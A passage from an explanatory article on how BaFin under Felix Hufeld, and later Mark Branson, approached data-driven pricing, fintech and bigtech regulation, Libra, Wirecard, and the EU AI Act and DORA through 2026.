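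Most respondents thought competition would prevent this. They argued that a firm can take the whole surplus only if it has a monopoly or colludes with its rivals, and that big data also makes it easier for customers to find alternatives. Some said that customers who give away their data are themselves responsible for the consequences. Others replied that a few online platforms already had enough power to take part of the surplus. State secretary Kukies took a middle position in BaFin's *We have to seize the opportunities AI presents* (2019), saying that the limit is reached when a company exploits its market power at consumers' expense.

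The competition argument is convincing for standard car insurance, which customers can compare within minutes, but weaker for the tailored products that worried Hufeld. He was warning about what the technology made possible, and did not name a German bank or insurer that priced in this way. Some respondents said that firms were not yet using financial and behavioural data widely outside their core business.

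Hufeld also relied on the simpler test from BaFin's six theses, that firms should use data for customers and not against them. In the insurance example, this test works less well for the €2,200 premium than for the €320 one. The higher premium is clearly against the interests of the 100 customers, but it reflects their risk, and Hufeld did not want to ban risk-based prices.

Discrimination can also be unintentional. Insurers may not set premiums by sex. But a firm that knows nine characteristics of a customer can often infer a tenth, as Hufeld pointed out, so a model may in effect price by sex without data on customers' sex. He wanted firms to prevent this and let outsiders check, but admitted that researchers had no generally accepted mathematical definition of discrimination. Respondents suggested that two people with the same risk-relevant features should pay the same price. Some added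 that a firm can rule out the influence of a characteristic only if it has data on that characteristic. Firms may therefore need to collect more data about customers to protect them from discrimination.

### Consent and trust

Hufeld did not consider a customer's consent sufficient. In the 2018 article he named three conditions for data sovereignty, meaning customers' control over their own data: clear information, the ability to withdraw consent later, and a real choice. To support withdrawal, he suggested attaching a note to each piece of data that lists who may use it and for what, with a log of every access. He thought customers had no real choice when they had to either hand over extensive data or do without the product. He also thought people were not deciding freely when they gave access to their social media accounts to get better terms.

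The invented example shows how a discount can put pressure on people who have not agreed to share their data. Suppose the insurer offers the €200 price to anyone whose data prove a low risk, and 800 of the 900 low-risk customers accept. The other 100 prefer to keep their data private. The insurer cannot distinguish them from the 100 high-risk customers, so it must charge both groups €1,200, the average of their expected costs. A healthy customer who keeps their data private then pays €1,000 a year more than one who shares it. As more low-risk customers accept the offer, the price for the rest approaches €2,200.

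Some respondents warned that lower prices for more data could undermine people's right to decide about their own information. One proposal was a binding definition of the data an insurer needs, so that nobody who provides only that data is refused, but its supporters could not say what price such customers should pay. Others preferred to leave this to the market, where some firms already advertised contracts that require little data, and thought it pointless to make companies offer outdated products. Hufeld had not decided whether every firm should offer an alternative or whether it was enough for one to exist somewhere on the market. In the interview printed with the replies, he asked at what point a slightly better risk assessment no longer justifies collecting more data, and wanted society to set the limits.

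Hufeld also appealed to firms' self-interest. In Washington in 2018 he advised companies to weigh what they earn from personal data against the possible damage to their reputation, even where customers have formally consented. If customers lose trust, they stop providing the data on which the new services depend. This gives firms a good reason to prevent leaks and open misuse, but less reason to avoid a hidden surcharge of €120, because the customer may never find out. Hufeld had written that consumers can hardly tell whether a firm is using their data to discriminate against them. In the insurance example, a firm that limits its use of data also loses its low-risk customers to a rival, unless they value trust more than a saving of €200.

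Many respondents did not want BaFin to strengthen customers' control over their data at all. They wanted it to pursue breaches of consumer law and leave the rest to other authorities and to education. Kukies likewise assigned data protection to the federal commissioner and the authorities of the *Länder*, the German states. Hufeld agreed that these authorities were primarily responsible, but he listed three situations in which BaFin might act:

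- A fine for a data breach is so large that it threatens the firm's solvency.
- Violations are so frequent that BaFin doubts whether the business is properly organised.
- A firm breaks the rules systematically and on purpose, which calls its managers' fitness into question.

All three concern firms that have broken data protection law. They give BaFin no power over lawful but harsh uses of data, such as the €1,200 premium.

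### What the law has decided since

On 7 December 2023, the EU Court of Justice strengthened the position of people like Hufeld's refused borrower. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, and a person who had been refused a bank loan. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay, and the lender decides whether to lend. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) if the lender relies heavily on it. The GDPR prohibits such decisions in principle. It allows exceptions, for instance where the customer explicitly consents, but the customer can then demand a human review and contest the result. A man in the 5% can therefore try to show that the score is wrong about him, but he has no right to the loan.

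The EU's AI Act also covers part of the insurance question. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they assess people's creditworthiness (unless they are used to detect fraud) or if they assess risks and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Providers of such systems must manage risks, use suitable data, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Act does not cap premiums or guarantee anyone cover, so an insurer that meets every requirement may still charge the €2,200.

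The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also addresses the respondents' condition. It allows more firms to process especially sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, to find and correct bias in AI systems. They may do so only in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards.

BaFin began oversight under the AI Act in July 2026. It started with banned practices, transparency duties and firms' efforts to train their staff, and will add high-risk systems in December 2027, according to a dpa report in Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Finanzaufsicht*. In extreme cases, fines can reach €35 million or 7% of annual turnover. Branson promised that BaFin would ensure fair access to financial services and that AI would discriminate against nobody. Hufeld had set the same goal in 2019, when BaFin could pursue it only under its general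 consumer mandate.

Under the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), BaFin oversees AI systems directly connected with regulated financial business at the supervised firms that the law lists. Credit agencies are not on the list, so their scores appear to fall to the federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), which is responsible wherever the law names no other authority. BaFin would then check a bank's own credit model, while the Bundesnetzagentur would check the score that the bank feeds into it from a credit agency such as SCHUFA. Customers can complain to the Bundesnetzagentur in either case, and it forwards complaints about BaFin's firms to BaFin.

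Car insurance, Hufeld's standard example of a price that must match risk, is not on the AI Act's high-risk list. In August 2025, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) issued an opinion on insurers' AI systems that the Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk. EIOPA told national supervisors to expect insurers to provide fair treatment of customers, sound data, records, explanations and human oversight, in proportion to the risk. The opinion interprets existing insurance law and adds no new duties, so supervisors still have to judge case by case when a driver's premium stops reflecting risk and becomes unfair.

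## Same business, same risk, same rules

EIOPA's opinion covers insurers but not a technology company that records how people drive and sells the results to insurers, although the company's data may influence premiums just as much. Hufeld's general answer to such differences was the principle "same business, same risk, same rules", which BaFin also included in its six theses of 2018.

Hufeld did not coin the slogan. In October 2015, Mai and Kaya (2015) of Deutsche Bank Research asked whether fintechs could survive "same risk - same regulation". Restoy's *Regulating fintech* (2021) traces the idea to the financial industry, which did not want new competitors to have a lighter regulatory burden. In May 2016, Hufeld called it the motto for BaFin's work and applied it to banks as well. He said supervisors could neither put up barriers to protect established companies nor give newcomers special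 treatment.

Hufeld added in the same speech that BaFin would apply the principle "in proportion", so a small firm with simple business would need less elaborate controls than a large bank. At BaFin-Tech that June he said that business models below the threshold for supervision were possible and welcome. He had given crowdfunding as an example in an interview in Kreditwesen's *Harmonisierte Aufsicht* (2016). The legislature wanted to leave fintechs as much freedom as possible up to a certain size, he said, so supervision of crowdfunding began only at a total of €2.5 million, under further conditions.

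He later used the principle against other requests for special treatment. In January 2017 he said that BaFin's work was "supervision, not business development". A year later he rejected a "regulatory bonus" for worthy political aims such as green finance, infrastructure or digitalisation. As a warning, he cited the American policy of helping poorer households buy homes, which he said had ended in disaster because financial regulation was too weak. In November 2019 he wanted international rules to be based on the principle, since firms could otherwise exploit differences between countries.

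The difficulty lies in deciding what counts as the same. In the Kreditwesen interview, Hufeld defended requiring less capital from insurers than from banks for the same mortgages, which banks' representatives had complained about. He said insurers had more stable, longer-term funding and had to meet stricter requirements on how much they lent against a property. His principle therefore permits different rules for different types of company doing the same business, as long as a supervisor can point to a difference in risk.

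### Fintechs and the sandbox

Equal rules can be hard for a start-up to meet. National Law Review's *British start-ups in the financial sector enjoy more freedom* lists initial capital, a risk management system, competent managers and secure IT as possible requirements for a licence. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority therefore created a regulatory sandbox, in which a firm tests a product on the market for a limited time under simplified rules and close supervision.

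Hufeld ruled out a regulatory sandbox in January 2016, saying there would be no "little buckets and spades" for German fintechs. In *@BaFinSandbox on Twitter*, the consultant Barkow describes the debate that followed and reports that PayPal's chief executive, Dan Schulman, called for a sandbox at Davos the same month. According to Fleischer (2016), BaFin also declined to open a British-style advice office in Frankfurt's fintech centre, but the banks still thought it favoured start-ups.

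The best argument for a sandbox is that nobody yet knows the risks of a new business. *Regulating fintech in the EU* makes this argument, and argues that firms and supervisors would learn from each other during a test, which would reduce uncertainty about the rules. Danker (2016), a member of BaFin's staff, acknowledged the uncertainty in *FinTechs*, writing that two business models may look alike but differ in whether they need a licence.

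A sandbox need not contradict Hufeld's principle either. An article in Kreditwesen (2021) proposed letting a fintech submit some documents late, with extra conditions to compensate. Supervisors and the firm would then agree on limits and measurable goals for a test. The rules would depend on the firm's size, customers and risks, which is close to what Hufeld meant by proportionality. The banks accepted sandboxes in the German Banking Industry Committee's *GBIC answer to the EBA Discussion Paper on Fintech* (2017), on the one condition that investors be protected "from the very first euro invested".

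The law supported Hufeld's position, since BaFin has no power to exempt anyone from mandatory rules. Whether the legislature should have given it that power is a separate question. According to National Law Review, many fintechs did not want an exemption anyway because they feared that a "regulatory honeymoon" would damage their reputation, and a start-up could always work with a licensed partner until it was ready to apply for its own licence. The digital industry's association, Bitkom (2017), also supported "same business same rules".

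BaFin has kept to this position. Raimund Röseler, its head of banking supervision, argued in bank und markt's *Für Bigtechs gelten die gleichen Regeln* (2022) that the large number of German fintechs showed equal treatment did not hold back innovation, but that number cannot show how many there would have been with a sandbox. Meyer, Fidan and colleagues confirm in *Fintech 2026* (2026) that Germany has no regulatory sandbox, only a BaFin unit that answers start-ups' questions. Station Frankfurt's *TechQuartier launches the Tech & Data Lab Frankfurt* (2026) reported that a "financial sandbox" had opened in Frankfurt that year, but its first stage is a simulated market. Firms can test software there without touching live operations, so they need no exemption from the rules.

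### Regulating banks or banking

The banks' main complaint was that the rules depend on the type of company rather than the service it provides. A bank's payments subsidiary must meet capital and other requirements because it belongs to a banking group, while a technology company offering the same service does not. Linklaters' *How level should the regulatory playing field be* quotes an expert report's similar point that competitors in the EU may face markedly different standards because they hold different kinds of licence. Activity-based regulation would remedy this by applying the same rules to everyone who provides a given service.

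Fernando Restoy, who chaired the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the bank for central banks, thought this remedy was right for some rules but dangerous for others. He thought anti-money-laundering checks and consumer protection duties should be the same for every provider, and on paper they mostly were. Solvency rules should differ, because the same activity can carry different risks.

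Suppose two lenders each lend €100 million to the same shops, and €10 million is never repaid. The first lent its shareholders' money, so only they lose money. The second is a bank that lent €92 million of deposits and €8 million of its own capital. It can no longer repay all its depositors, who may rush to withdraw their money and spread the panic to other banks. Giving both lenders the same capital rules would either burden the first needlessly or leave the second with too little capital. Hufeld had applied the same reasoning to insurers' mortgages.

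For bigtechs, Restoy went further and wanted more rules for whole companies. *Regulating big techs in finance* (Carstens, Claessens and colleagues, 2021), which Restoy co-wrote, explains why. A bigtech uses data from its shops or social networks to offer financial services, the services attract more users, and the users produce more data. Bigtechs can grow very fast this way. In China, two companies came to handle 94% of mobile payments. The paper argues that licences for payment firms were designed for small money-transfer businesses.

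Risks also come from combining businesses in one group. A group might run an online marketplace, lend to its merchants, process their payments and host the computer systems of 200 banks, with each business meeting the rules for its own activity. If the group's data centres failed for a week, the merchants would sell nothing and miss their loan repayments, payments would stop, and the banks could not serve their customers. A supervisor who looked only at the lending would not have seen how much depended on the data centres.

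Agustín Carstens, then head of the BIS, later set out three ways to regulate such groups. Finextra's *BIS boss says Big Tech financial rules are not fit for purpose* describes two of them, which were to ban combining bigtech and regulated finance, or to separate the financial business from the rest. The third, according to ThePrint, was to set requirements for governance, conduct and resilience across the whole group. MLex's *Big Tech’s entry into financial sector poses threats that should be tracked* notes that the BIS had earlier favoured activity-based rules, in its 2019 annual report. Central Banking's *Global big tech regulation needed, says BIS paper* reports that a later BIS working paper still called them a good starting point.

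### Companies that need no licence

Hufeld's principle works when a technology company does business that requires a licence: if Google offers banking, it needs a banking licence. Even then, he told Kreditwesen, a company could serve German customers over the internet without operating in Germany, and only international agreements could remove that grey area. Hufeld also saw a different gap, because a company can matter to finance without doing anything that requires a licence. In January 2018 he asked, "Are we still supervising the right companies at all?"

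In Munich in October 2019, he described how this could happen. The EU's second payment services directive, PSD2, required banks to share customers' account data with other licensed or registered providers if the customer agreed. Bigtechs already had the customers, capital and expertise to use the data. They could come between banks and their customers, and smaller banks unable to build a platform would lose income and knowledge of their customers. In the worst case, one platform would win the whole market, and banks would compete for a place on it under its owner's rules. Hufeld left the competition questions to the antitrust authorities, but he thought supervisors should watch for discrimination and excessive dependence on one platform.

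Dependence could also arise out of customers' sight. In Washington in 2018, Hufeld said that a company could become systemically important indirectly, by selling many banks the same risk calculations or infrastructure. He compared such companies to rating agencies. Before the financial crisis, investors and banks around the world had relied on a few agencies' judgements of mortgage securities, so they all shared the agencies' mistakes.

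He proposed several remedies between 2018 and 2019:

- Regulators should examine whether to widen the definition of systemic importance, so that they could act on companies that are neither banks nor insurers.
- Bigtechs might have duties of conduct like those of listed companies. A listed carmaker must publish news that could move its share price, although BaFin does not supervise the making of cars.
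- Cloud providers might have to meet direct requirements, limited to the services that matter to finance.
- Supervision of activities should "enhance, but not replace" supervision of whole companies.

Hufeld did not want BaFin to supervise bigtechs "as a whole". He and Restoy both rejected replacing entity-based rules for banks, so they disagreed only about bigtechs. Hufeld's approach is easier to carry out, since a financial supervisor has no expertise in search engines or warehouses. It offers less protection against the failure of the imagined group above, because the danger there comes from the links between businesses. He also never specified what conduct he would require of a bigtech, beyond the comparison with listed companies.

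Respondents to BaFin's consultation agreed on little. Even those who accepted the existing rules complained of unequal treatment. Some said that fintechs did not help to pay for supervision and that bigtechs could offer financial services free by subsidising them from other business. Several wanted PSD2 to be reciprocal, so that bigtechs would have to open their data too. Insurers wanted access to vehicle data, which they need to price policies by driving behaviour.

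Respondents disagreed about whether systemic importance needed a new definition. Some called this premature and wanted empirical proof that big data and AI increased the danger at all, because a larger number of providers might make the system less dependent on any one bank. Others wanted the definition to include fintechs and bigtechs, and some even saw a reason for a "Basel V". One practical suggestion was to treat important suppliers as critical infrastructure and set minimum technical standards for them. Such standards fit the risk better than extra capital, the usual remedy for systemic banks, because extra capital does not get a failed data centre running again.

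### Libra

Facebook announced Libra, a digital currency to be backed by a reserve of assets, in June 2019. That November Hufeld said that issuing money was a prerogative of public institutions and should remain so, because only they could maintain trust in a currency over long periods. He agreed with the French and German finance ministers, who refused to accept private parallel currencies. But he did not reject the technology. He said "the jury is still out" on whether Libra could become an efficient cross-border payment system without becoming a currency under private control, which he thought would decide its fate.

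This position does not follow from "same business, same risk, same rules". Under that principle, Facebook could issue money if it met the same requirements as other issuers, but Hufeld objected to any private company doing this business on such a scale. The project, later renamed Diem, ended in January 2022 with the sale of its assets. The EU's regulation on cryptoassets, MiCA, has since set a similar limit. Companies may issue tokens backed by a basket of assets, but they must stop issuing more of a token once people use it for over a million payments and €200 million a day within one currency area.

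### Wirecard

Wirecard, a company near Munich that processed card payments for online shops, was a test of these ideas. BaFin supervised its subsidiary Wirecard Bank, but the parent, Wirecard AG, counted as a technology company. Supervisors examine a whole group if its parent is a financial holding company, which depends on whether its subsidiaries are mainly banks or other financial firms. According to the Finance Ministry's report to the Bundestag in July 2020, BaFin and the Bundesbank had decided in 2017 that Wirecard AG was not a financial holding company.

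In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist, and within days it filed for insolvency. Because of the classification, banking supervisors oversaw the bank but not the group's business in Asia, where the missing money was supposed to be. This supports Restoy's case for supervising whole groups, but group supervision might still have missed the fraud, since the auditors had access to the whole group and approved its accounts for years.

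The case also raises a problem for Hufeld's own proposal. As a listed company, Wirecard AG already had the disclosure duties that he had presented in January 2019 as a model for bigtechs. Such duties do little when a company lies and nobody checks. A private body, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), had first responsibility for examining listed companies' accounts, and BaFin could take over only in certain cases.

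BaFin also made mistakes unrelated to classification. In February 2019, after the *Financial Times* reported suspected false accounting at Wirecard, BaFin banned new bets against the company's shares for two months. In April it filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists. The European Securities and Markets Authority reviewed the supervision of Wirecard's accounts in November 2020 and criticised how BaFin and FREP had monitored and examined the company. It found that the two bodies understood their roles differently. It also saw a risk of influence from the Finance Ministry and faulted BaFin's controls on its employees' shareholdings.

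In his New Year address of 21 January 2021, Hufeld wrote that trust had been lost and that BaFin would help to rebuild it. He welcomed a bill to give BaFin stronger powers over company accounts. A week later, BaFin reported one of its employees to prosecutors on suspicion of insider trading in Wirecard securities. The next day, 29 January, the Finance Ministry announced that Hufeld would leave.

The bill became law that year. Röseler said it also gave supervisors access to companies that do outsourced work for banks, which was part of what Hufeld had asked for.

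### BaFin under Branson

Mark Branson kept the principle, with "risks" in the plural. In *Not the time for softening the rules*, Branson (2022) repeated almost exactly Hufeld's position that BaFin would neither shield established companies nor give newcomers a head start. He added that consumers must not serve as guinea pigs for risky innovations. A presentation by Fußwinkel, Binger and Sievert (2022) lists the principle and the rejection of a sandbox among BaFin's basic positions.

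BaFin's enforcement became stricter. PYMNTS's *Germany’s Financial Regulator BaFin Set to Relax Crackdown on FinTechs* reports that BaFin sanctioned about a dozen online banks and payment firms, including by limiting how many customers they could add. BaFin later planned to loosen some of these sanctions. Röseler had said in 2022 that compliance at such firms had sometimes failed to keep up with growth. Equal rules already applied to these fast-growing firms, and the sanctions were a way to make them comply.

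### Bigtechs in European finance by 2026

The main bigtechs have not become large European banks. In 2021, according to Restoy, they typically held no banking licence in the EU and worked with established banks. Their most visible financial business is payments, where the law has moved towards what the banks wanted, which is access in both directions. Röseler pointed out that German law obliges large technical providers to open their payment infrastructure to banks and other payment firms. In 2024 Apple made a binding commitment to the European Commission to let rival payment apps use the iPhone's contactless chip. The EU's Digital Markets Act also restricts how the largest platforms may combine data and favour their own services, so competition law now addresses some of Hufeld's worries about data monopolies.

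Bigtechs have become far more important as suppliers, as Hufeld had expected. In Paris in 2019 he supported a plan by the three European supervisory authorities to oversee critical providers, and DORA put it into practice. In November 2025 the authorities designated the first 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, SAP, Deutsche Telekom and IBM. The list also includes Bloomberg and the data business of the London Stock Exchange Group, so the oversight covers some of the data sellers that Hufeld compared to rating agencies.

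DORA combines the two approaches. The authorities choose whole companies, but they oversee only the technology services that those companies provide to finance. They can demand information, inspect premises and recommend changes. A provider that refuses to cooperate faces daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. But a provider may reject a recommendation, and supervisors can then order banks to suspend or end their contracts with it as a last resort. A bank that depends on a single cloud provider would struggle to obey quickly, so the threat is less credible against the providers that banks depend on most.

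DORA deals with resilience and does not set capital requirements for a bigtech, limit its pricing power or examine how it uses customers' data. It also exempts some suppliers from designation, such as companies that serve only their own group. None of the first 19 designated companies is primarily a developer of AI models, so a bank that bases its credit decisions on such a developer's model has to manage that dependence itself.
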